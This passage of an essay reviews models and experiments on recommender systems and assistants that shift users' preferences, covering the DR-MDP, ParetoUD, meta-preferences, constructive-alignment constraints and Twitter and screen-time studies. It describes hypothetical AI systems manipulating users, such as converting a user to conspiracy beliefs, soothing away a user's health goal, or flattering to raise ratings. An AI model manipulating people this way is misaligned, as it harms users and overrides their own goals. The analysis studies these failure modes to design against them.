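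She can do so by refusing. She gets nothing this time and calm music from then on. Let $\gamma$ be her discount factor. Refusing is worth $5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and accepting the singer every time is worth $4/(1-\gamma)$, so she refuses only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a *critical horizon*. If $r_b$ is her reward from the content she really wants and $r_a$ is her reward from the tempting content, she steers the algorithm only if

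$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

The left-hand side is roughly how many steps ahead she looks, and here it has to exceed 5. It would have to exceed 10 if the singer were worth 4.5, but only 1.25 if the singer were worth 1. Content almost as good as what she would rather see is therefore the hardest to get rid of. A user who looks far enough ahead loses a fixed amount while she teaches the algorithm. Otherwise, she loses about 1 at every step for as long as she uses the app.

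A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Suppose clicking it costs her 0.5 in effort. She can now click whenever the singer comes up and still accept the singer just under half the time, which is worth about $2-0.5=1.5$ to her instead of nothing. With a click cost of $c$, and with $k$ as the ratio of the calm session's length to the singer's, the critical horizon becomes

$$\frac{r_b-(k\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}$$

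With $k=0.5$, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to give up the singer altogether to tell the algorithm what she wants. The effort of pressing the button doesn't help in this formula, and an easier button would shorten the horizon further, toward 3 as the effort approaches zero.

This remedy may not work for the users who need it most. Users in Shirali's model discount the future at a constant rate and can always refuse. If the listener instead has a present bias of $\beta=0.5$ and doesn't know it, she will always intend to refuse next time, because refusing now rather than at the next recommendation loses her 4 today and gains her 5 one step later, which feels like 2.5 at most.

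The model assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm already knows how each kind of user behaves, so it has no learning period. Its basic premise has some support, as Shirali cites two groups of researchers who found that people do adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations. The critical horizon comes from a theorem, and the paper does not measure how far ahead actual users look.

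### Is the reflective self the true one?

Every one of these models sides with reflection over impulse, and each relies on particular behaviour to show what the user thinks on reflection:

| Model | What the designer has to observe | Where reflection is supposed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Visit lengths, plus surveys, visit counts or responses to breaks | Decisions to visit, and to leave when nothing is tempting |
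| Anwar and colleagues | Choices, ratings, refusals and a survey about life off the platform | Ratings, more than choices |
| Shirali | Which recommendations users refuse, and clicks on a button | Decisions to accept or refuse |
| Agarwal and colleagues | When users come back | Return visits |

The entries in the right-hand column conflict. Starting a video is a reflective act in Shirali's game, but in Anwar and colleagues' model it is the point at which temptation harms the user. Shirali's assumption is wrong for someone who opens an app without thinking and then watches with full attention. A designer would have to find out which assumption fits, and may need different ones for different users.

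Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take the point of view of the long-run self and call its preferences the "actual" ones. Their formula gives no value to anything the user watches after she has had enough. That is too harsh, since people often enjoy the extra episode, but the main conclusion doesn't need such a strong assumption. If each extra item gave her a pleasure worth 0.5, her utility at $p=0.8$ would be 3 instead of 1, and making the content more moreish would still make her worse off. This remains true as long as an extra item is worth less to her than what she would otherwise be doing. That condition seems to hold for a person who stays up until two and is tired at work, but it may not hold for someone with an empty evening.

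The premise is weaker when the conflict is about what to watch. Someone who keeps putting off *Lawrence of Arabia* may be giving in to temptation, or she may have been wrong to think she wanted to watch a film of nearly four hours. Emily's restlessness in her chemistry course was better evidence of her goals than her plans were. Similarly, a viewer's failure to watch the films she rates most highly could be better evidence of what she wants than her ratings are. Anwar and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by leaving open what counts as enrichment. It can be a stated preference, a long-term benefit or anything else the user really wants to maximise. But these can conflict, and the method then promotes whatever her ratings reflect.

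They deny that their system is paternalistic, because every recommender has to serve one self or the other. They also suggest letting new users choose between their system and one that maximises engagement, and predict that users would always choose theirs, since it serves the self making the choice. Offering the choice is a good idea, but the prediction makes it hard to learn from the answer. A user who picks the engagement feed after a long day at work may be tired, or may have decided on reflection that she wants to be entertained. The offer would be more informative if the platform repeated it at different times of day and told her how she had answered before.

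Even a consistent answer would describe only her current tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the users in their model are static, while real users form habits. If a year of celebrity gossip made her sincerely like it, she might rate it highly, return for it daily and never want a break, and all these signals would indicate that the gossip was good for her.

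## Models of an assistant that can change what a person wants

In the second half of Carroll and colleagues' story about Alice, her assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she goes back to fast food without feeling guilty, and she ends up truly satisfied. When she first asked for help, Alice would have been horrified by this outcome. A model that holds her goals fixed can't represent this change in what she wants.

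### A reward function that can change

A *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, has states $S$ and actions $A$ like an ordinary MDP, and adds a set $\Theta$ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects how she would rate an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function

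$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so the machine's actions can change either.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

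| | Showing a conspiracy theory | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each row applies at all times, so natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, and influenced Bob wants to see them even if he stops being one. The best policy for natural Bob is never to show them, and the best for influenced Bob is always to show them. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, as in this example.

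A designer can turn the problem into an ordinary MDP by treating Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, but still has to decide which Bob's rating counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any such decision, provided that its states record enough history. The DR-MDP therefore doesn't let a machine do anything new, but it ensures that the designer makes this decision knowingly.

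They define a machine as influencing a person if her cognitive states change over time differently, or with different probabilities, than they would have if the machine had done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences her. This definition includes side effects. If a designer rewards a machine only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive even though the change itself earns no reward.

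### Rating each moment as it comes

One natural objective is to count each step as the person rates it at the time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period optimise something close to it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

If the machine always shows Bob conspiracy theories, he rates the first at −100 and each later one at 100. If it does nothing, he rates every step at 10.

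| Steps | Always showing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, the total is $100H-200$ with influence and $10H$ without it, so influence is better whenever $H$ is above 2. A stronger initial objection would only delay this. If natural Bob rated the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influence would be better once $H$ reached 13. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If she can be more satisfied per step on average after the change than before it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon requires changing her.

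A possible defense of this result, that Bob is better off as a believer if the numbers are right, assumes that welfare adds up over time and that the two Bobs use the same scale. If natural Bob should give his objection a larger number because so many years are at stake, influenced Bob could say the same about his approval, and neither would have a reason to stop raising his number.

Real-time reward is harder to defend when both selves prefer the same kind of answer. Suppose a user rates a plain answer at 5 and a flattering one at 0. Flattery improves her mood, and she then rates a plain answer at 25 and a flattering one at 20. The numbers are from Carroll and colleagues, but the flattery example is invented to illustrate them. She prefers plain answers by 5 points in either mood. Over three questions, plain answers score 15 in total, while two flattering answers followed by a plain one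 score $0+20+25=45$. A machine that maximised real-time reward would therefore flatter her even though both selves prefer plain answers.

### Holding people to where they started

A designer could instead score every step by the reward function the person had at the beginning, $R_{\theta_0}$. Later changes in what she wants don't affect the scoring, so the machine seems to have no incentive to cause them. This works for natural Bob, and the machine does not change him.

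But if Bob is already a believer when the machine first learns what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the machine would draw him back in, whatever he then said. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the machine has kept him a believer, he will ask for more. They give a similar example in which Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that used his first ratings to optimise long conversations would encourage those habits, even if he would later have questioned them.

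A fixed standard can also give the machine a reason to change the person. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The machine does best by his original standard if it makes him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This outcome rates 0 by his original standard, up from −1, but −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

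### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and rate each step of it at −10. An assistant that scores steps by his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one, while an assistant that maximises real-time reward doesn't motivate him.

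The earlier Derek has a better claim to authority than natural Bob's example alone suggests. Unlike Railton's dehydrated traveller, he isn't misinformed. He already accepts that poetry may make him unhappy, so the later Derek's misery as a poet doesn't prove that the ambition was a mistake. But the later Derek has to live with that misery, and he knows what writing every day is like, which his earlier self could only imagine. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to leave someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

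Neither "earlier selves have authority" nor "later selves have authority" gives a sensible answer in both cases. The reason for the change seems to matter more. Derek turned against poetry because he tried it, and Bob became a believer because a machine kept showing him conspiracy theories. An assistant could reasonably encourage Derek to spend a summer writing and then stop pushing, which would let his experience count without making it permanent. But the reward functions don't record why he changed his mind, so a machine that has only those functions couldn't distinguish his case from Bob's on that basis.

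Scoring by the person's last reward function doesn't solve the problem either. With this objective, the best policy for Derek is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of the years of writing that he hated at the time.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise: a person takes a weighted average of her different selves' utilities. If natural Bob has weight $w$, showing him a conspiracy theory is worth $-100w+100(1-w)$ and doing nothing is worth $10w-100(1-w)$, so doing nothing is better only if $w$ is above about 65%. The weights may also change. If Bob always gave 80% of the weight to his present self, natural Bob would want the machine to leave him alone and influenced Bob would want it to carry on. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward,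 but they similarly object that plans can become inconsistent when people reset their weights.

### Eight objectives

Two further cases help compare objectives. In the first, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she does, even for times when she will be tired again. The second is clickbait, which users rate highly at first but which leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations.

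Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What the machine maximises | Where it fails | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person rates it at the time | Bob becomes a believer | Influence |
| Final reward | Every step as the person rates it at the end | Bob becomes a believer, even if the machine acts only once | Influence |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have rated it at the start | Bob stays a believer if he starts as one, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet | Influence, including lock-in |
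| Natural shifts reward | Each step as the person would probably have rated it by then without the machine | Derek becomes a poet, because his ambition would have lasted | Influence for Derek, inaction for Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's cognitive states as they would have been | Diana stays on the couch | Inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, as the person rates it now | The user gets clickbait | Influence that pays off at once |
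| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Derek becomes a poet if the designer chooses his ambition | Influence, depending on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Benefits to any self, using only policies that no self rates below doing nothing | Diana stays on the couch | Inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive, since the machine can ignore every objection that the person will later drop. If the machine has one choice to make about Bob, acting leaves him a believer who rates the action at 100, while not acting leaves him a sceptic who rates the inaction at 10, so final reward favours acting. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered them or hidden something, their rating may reflect that. The comparison is somewhat simplified,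 because raters often judge answers to someone else's question.

Myopic reward keeps a machine from planning a long campaign, but it still encourages clickbait, which earns its reward in a single step. A longer horizon would take clickbait's later harm into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system discover strategies that make people addicted, so no horizon is safe against both. It also isn't always clear whether a system is myopic. Suppose a platform always recommends the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and keeps retraining its predictions on the results. It considers one recommendation at a time, but Carroll and colleagues argue that under mild assumptions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

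ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making things worse for another. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which is best, but all three think staying undecided is worst, so the machine may encourage either career.

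This lets every self veto action but not inaction, so it makes no difference that energetic Diana rates doing nothing at −100. Because the set $\Theta$ includes every self that some policy could produce, the rule also allows a machine to do less the better it is at manipulation. If an assistant were able to turn Alice into someone who hated advice, for example, that possible Alice could veto even a polite reminder.

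Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of natural Bob, so no rule that uses only the numbers can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If it is right to nudge Diana and right to leave Bob alone, the designer needs information that the rewards don't contain. This result is firmer than the failures in the table, which come from small invented examples. Those examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it would.

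### Whether the person wanted to change

Second-order preferences may supply the missing information, and Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that nothing else can. Tired Diana and natural Bob give the machine's actions the same ratings, but tired Diana may wish she wanted to run, while natural Bob has no wish to become a believer.

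Ashton and Franklin distinguish several questions that a system might ask:

- *Does she like having this preference?* With a guilty pleasure, she doesn't.
- *Does she want to have it in future?* One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wants to like them more, so as not to miss out on the dishes that use them.
- *Does she accept the way in which it would change?* People are generally glad to change by learning or gaining experience, and mind more when somebody else changes them deliberately without permission.

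A person may wish she had different preferences without wanting an assistant to change them. For example, she may be content to keep a guilty pleasure for the rest of her life, or she may want to like opera but refuse to let an app condition her to like it.

Earlier proposals tried to do without such questions. One was *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Its method first infers from users' histories what they prefer and how those preferences change, assuming that people choose by Boltzmann rationality. It then penalises a recommender for causing shifts that wouldn't have happened naturally. The paper defines natural shifts as those a user would undergo if the system showed her a random selection of items. The researchers tested the method on simulated users.

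The natural shifts objective in the table uses a related idea. Suppose that without the system, a viewer would have a 70% chance of still preferring documentaries next month and a 30% chance of preferring comedies instead. If she would rate a certain comedy 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, the comedy scores $0.7\times2+0.3\times8=3.8$. The system can't raise this score by making her love comedies, because the percentages are based on what she would prefer without it.

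Estimating the shifts in advance is useful however a designer uses the estimate, because a designer can't ask users about a change that no one foresaw. Penalising the shifts is more doubtful. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but object that it ignores whether the user welcomes the change. A random selection of recipes would never lead the mushroom-hater to like mushrooms, so the method would penalise a recommender for helping him. If most of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, a random selection could make a viewer fond of gossip, and the method would treat this change as natural.

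ParetoUD has a similar problem with the mushrooms. Suppose he rates a mushroom dinner at −3 and an ordinary one at 0, and would need five mushroom dinners to acquire the taste. His present reward function gives the five dinners a total of −15, so ParetoUD rules out a change that he wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign values to changes from one reward function to another. If coming to like mushrooms were worth 20 to him, the total would rise to 5, and his present self would accept the change. His later selves would accept it too if they still valued the change, since they would dislike the mushrooms less.

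Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user, it could tell her before showing the recommendation, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, with examples, and let her correct them. She could explain, for instance, that she watched three musicals from the 1970s because her mother was staying.

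Ashton and Franklin admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could change the second-order preferences first. A video app might spend a month making a user admire people who are "open to anything" and then ask whether she would like to become more open to gambling. Second-order preferences are more stable than first-order ones, but events such as a serious illness can change them. How easily a recommender could change them is unknown, and Ashton and Franklin leave that question for further research. There is some reason to expect systems to do this, because a recommender predicts people better if it makes them more predictable. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) and Jiang and colleagues (2019), among others, showed this in simulations.

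One precaution is to use only the second-order preferences a person had before the system could affect them, much as Armstrong suggested relying on the past year's behaviour. This would stop the video app, but it would also ignore anything the user had sincerely learned since then.

The claim that *only* second-order preferences can reveal manipulation seems too strong. If Diana's trainer gets her to run by inventing a medical scare, it has manipulated her, even if she always wanted to become a runner. An observer could know this from the lie alone. Second-order preferences are better evidence when everything the system shows is true and the only question is whether the person wanted the change it causes.

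### Limits on how far a machine may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that machines can't avoid influencing people's preferences, and that many of the resulting changes are natural and expected. They consider ParetoUD too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing. They want to allow influence within limits.

Their model divides a person's preference state $\theta_t$ into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they represent the person's beliefs $b_t$ separately. They also separate the machine's action $a_t$ from the *interaction structure* $m_t$, which is how the system presents information and frames options. Designers and institutions control $m_t$. If a viewer's tastes change after an update, this separation could help an investigator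 work out whether the recommendations or the autoplay button caused the change.

The machine tries to raise an estimate of the person's true well-being over a *trajectory* $\tau$, a whole course of events, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", but a designer sets them, and none of the formulas includes the person's own view about whether she wants to change.

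*Reflective endorsement* limits how much she may regret the trajectory when it is over:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is her preference state at the final time $T$, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures her dissatisfaction, judged from that state. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designer will accept.

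*Inner coherence* limits the conflict between layers, added up over time. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how strongly the layers recommend different actions, the constraint is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $s_t$ now includes her beliefs as well as the state of the world, and $\gamma$ can reduce the weight on distant conflicts.

*Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline policy $\pi_0$:

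$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all }t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B$$

The function $d$ measures distance. The baseline need not be inaction. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing with a human tutor.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, in expectation, from one step to the next. It doesn't cover moral disagreements. The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, has no formula. When the machine is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, including her ability to change her mind.

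### Whether a machine can create its own approval

A person's final preferences are partly the machine's work, so Bob is a natural test for reflective endorsement. Kanwal and Tran leave $D_{\text{refl}}$ open. One simple way to fill it in is to take the best total that the final Bob could have given to any course of events, and subtract the total he gives to what happened. Over three steps:

| What the machine does | Final Bob | His rating | The best he could have had | $D_{\text{refl}}$ |
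|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Natural | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Shows three conspiracy theories | Influenced | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Shows two, then stops | Natural | −190 | 30 | 220 |

Leaving Bob alone and converting him completely both get a perfect score. The only machine in the table that can violate the reflective endorsement constraint is the one that stops and lets him recover. Because reflective endorsement is a constraint rather than an objective, it doesn't by itself reward converting Bob, whereas the final reward objective does. But once a machine has begun to influence him, the constraint gives it a reason to finish converting him.

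The same thing happens with Alice. If her assistant orders burgers while she is still worried about her health, she will regret them and the assistant may break the constraint. Soothing her worries removes the regret, so a constraint meant to protect her later judgement gives the assistant a reason to change it.

The choice of $T$ also matters. Derek approves of his years as a poet if the evaluation comes after he has stopped writing, but not if it comes a month earlier. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement depends on the horizon and mention evaluating it over a period instead. This would help with Derek, but with Bob only if the period included some time before his conversion.

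Other constraints protect Bob better. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so making him believe them violates epistemic integrity. Bounded influence, as written, protects him only partly, because it limits the distance between *average* preference states. If natural Bob is 0 on a scale and influenced Bob is 1, a limit of 0.1 rules out converting him with certainty. But a machine that converted him with probability 0.1 and otherwise did nothing would move the average by 0.1, and so stay within $\delta_{\max}$. A machine that tossed a coin and pushed a political moderate to the far left or the far right would not move the average at all. A designer could fix this by limiting the average distance between natural and influenced preference states instead.

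$\delta_{\max}$ limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. This helps against slow drift, because a shift of 0.3 counts the same whether it happens over a year or overnight. The total budget $B$ restricts lasting changes. With $B=10$, a shift of 0.3 uses up the budget in about 33 steps.

Alice's case is harder because her assistant can soothe her without lying or making her beliefs less accurate. It could stop mentioning her health, send her true stories about the joy of eating with friends, and praise her when she relaxes.

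Inner coherence would even favour it. Suppose she would pick the salad 90% of the time if guided only by her health goal, and 10% of the time if guided only by her cravings. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, the conflict is about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to 0 if the assistant helps her lose the cravings, which makes both figures 90%, but also if the assistant talks her out of the health goal, which makes both 10%. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to adjust to deeper commitments and not the reverse, but the formula gives the same result either way.

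Empowerment protects Alice only while the assistant is unsure what she wants. It was unsure mainly because her goal conflicted with her cravings. Once she orders burgers every night and says that she is happy, the assistant can be confident about what she wants, so empowerment constrains it less.

The remaining option is bounded influence. How well it protects a person depends on the baseline and on two numbers that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave for others to set. A tight limit would stop the assistant from soothing Alice, but it would also stop a trainer from turning Diana into a runner. Kanwal and Tran admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction, because the machine may then have to intervene to preserve that person's agency.

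A designer could also take into account the person's own judgement beforehand. Pettigrew proposed in 2022 that a nudge is acceptable if people judge it beneficial both before and after it happens. He was responding to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who had suggested it was enough for people to judge themselves better off afterwards. In the formula above, his proposal would mean limiting $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_0)$ as well as $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$. Natural Bob rates three conspiracy theories at −300 when he could have had 30, so the gap is 330 and the machine would have to leave him alone. The Alice who asked for help would refuse to be soothed. The man who wants to like mushrooms would agree to the dinners beforehand, if his rating includes the value of acquiring the taste, and would be glad of them afterwards.

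Requiring both judgements protects people from a machine that tries to change them, but it doesn't help someone who already needed to change. If Bob were already a believer, he would refuse in advance to let anyone talk him out of it, and Charlie might refuse to let a chatbot challenge his unhealthy thoughts. Epistemic integrity would still permit a machine to correct factual errors that Bob asked about and leave him to decide whether he still believed. That may not be enough for Charlie, whose trouble may not rest on any factual error.

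## Experiments with feeds and tools that follow users' stated intentions

The models of recommender systems assume that people engage with content they would not choose on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this assumption on Twitter by asking users whether they wanted to see the tweets its algorithm had chosen for them.

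In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of answers. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and covered the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed was the baseline, since it depends on whom the user decided to follow and not on a prediction of what she will click. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. The researchers scored "no" as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1.

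| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | 0.06 higher |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | 0.18 lower |
| Author sounds angry | 0.47 higher |
| Reader feels angry | 0.27 higher |
| Reader feels happy | 0.12 higher |
| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | 0.24 higher |
| Reader thinks well of the opposing political side | 0.17 lower |

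The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much users' averages vary. Milli and colleagues had registered these outcomes in advance, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences, though the evidence is weakest for the first (p = 0.02).

The algorithm had little effect on how much users wanted the tweets they saw. On the scale from −1 to 1, it raised the average answer by 0.023 over all tweets, equivalent to about two in a hundred answers moving up one step. For political tweets it lowered the average by 0.065, equivalent to six or seven in a hundred answers moving down one step. The average answer was close to 0.5 for both feeds, so users mostly wanted what they saw. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, but judging by these answers, the extra time did not come from tweets they wanted much more.

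The audit can't detect the temptation that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, in which system 1 keeps a user watching after system 2 would have stopped. A user could want every tweet in her feed and still regret reading them for an hour.

### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty each user rated, breaking ties at random. This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used the feed. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

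However, almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preference might therefore show people more of what they already believe. The feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

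This result is a bigger problem for people who hope that stated preferences will improve public debate than for people who only want to serve the user. If a reader thinks it over and still wants to see her own side attack the other, the third feed gives her what she asked for. But the result is evidence against the idea that bias is impulsive and disappears on reflection. Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate.

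They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Users had only three possible answers, so ties were common and this rule could often affect the ranking. It greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. The researchers chose to favour civility, though, so a platform that adopted the rule would be adding a value of its own to its users' answers.

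The third feed also drew on a limited set of tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

It is also unclear how much participants reflected before answering. They rated about twenty tweets in half an hour, answering several questions about each. Rathje and colleagues had found that American adults think platforms should not amplify divisive content, so "no" may have seemed the respectable answer when participants were asked about an angry tweet. Some may have said "no" even though they enjoyed the anger.

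### Limits that people set for themselves

Survey answers don't require people to act on what they say. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to act on their wish to use their phones less, then recorded what they did. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

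The researchers randomly offered some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. When the time ran out, the tool blocked the app, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it. No one paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. On average, people with the tool would give up $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

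A separate randomly chosen group was offered $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, a fall of 39%. They used them 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that use is partly a habit, so that using an app less now makes a person want it less later.

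From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. They start from the 22 minutes that the limits saved and assume that the limits removed the whole problem. If the limits removed only part of it, the true effect would be larger. They then add the effect of habit, because using the apps less on one day reduces the desire to use them on later days. The 22 minutes come from the experiment, but the other 26 depend on the model, which assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. They report that other assumptions mostly give a higher figure, as does reweighting the sample to resemble American adults.

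The effect of self-control problems also varies widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a later paper on the same experiment, that these problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. A system that imposed the same limit on everyone would restrict many people who are content with their use.

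Treating use beyond a person's plan as a problem relies on the same normative assumption that economists make when they set present bias aside to measure welfare. The evidence for that assumption is better than usual here, because participants kept their limits for weeks, felt the inconvenience each time an app closed, and could have removed the limits by the next day. They had therefore faced temptation many times when they decided to keep the limits, unlike someone who makes a plan before ever facing it.

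Some participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues may have set screen-time limits to please the researchers. Carrera and colleagues had already shown that people sometimes take up commitment contracts for that reason, or by mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them also scored higher on other measures of wanting to cut down. This seems to be good evidence that the demand exists, but weaker evidence of its size, because the surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without that guidance.

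Participants in both groups became less likely to use their phones for longer than they intended or to lose sleep because of them. Overall well-being improved less. Payment raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and the tool raised it by 0.04, though that increase could be due to chance. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People may therefore have good reason to want less of something even if having less doesn't make them much happier. The 2026 paper also estimates that overuse costs the average person about $4.62 every three weeks, but notes that social media can still be worth far more than that to its users.

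These results all date from 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the participants' average age was 34. Short-video feeds have since spread across the platforms and may be harder to stop watching.

### The queue and the film

A person can also have conflicting preferences about which item to choose. In an earlier study, Milkman and colleagues examined the order in which customers of Quickflix, a film-rental service, rented and returned DVDs. Anwar and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a difference between the films people put in their rental queue and the order in which they watch them.

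A rental queue has an advantage over a survey as evidence of what people want, because customers expect to receive the films they choose. But when a customer rents a film and doesn't watch it, as with *Lawrence of Arabia*, we still can't tell whether the mistake was renting it or not watching it.

### Telling a recommender what to show

If clicks and queues are both ambiguous, a user could explain herself in words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that accepts written requests, such as "Movies with a green ogre". An ordinary recommender gives each item $i$ a score for each user $u$, based mostly on predicted engagement. CTRL-Rec adds a second term for the request $r$:

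$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i)+w\,v(u,i,r)$$
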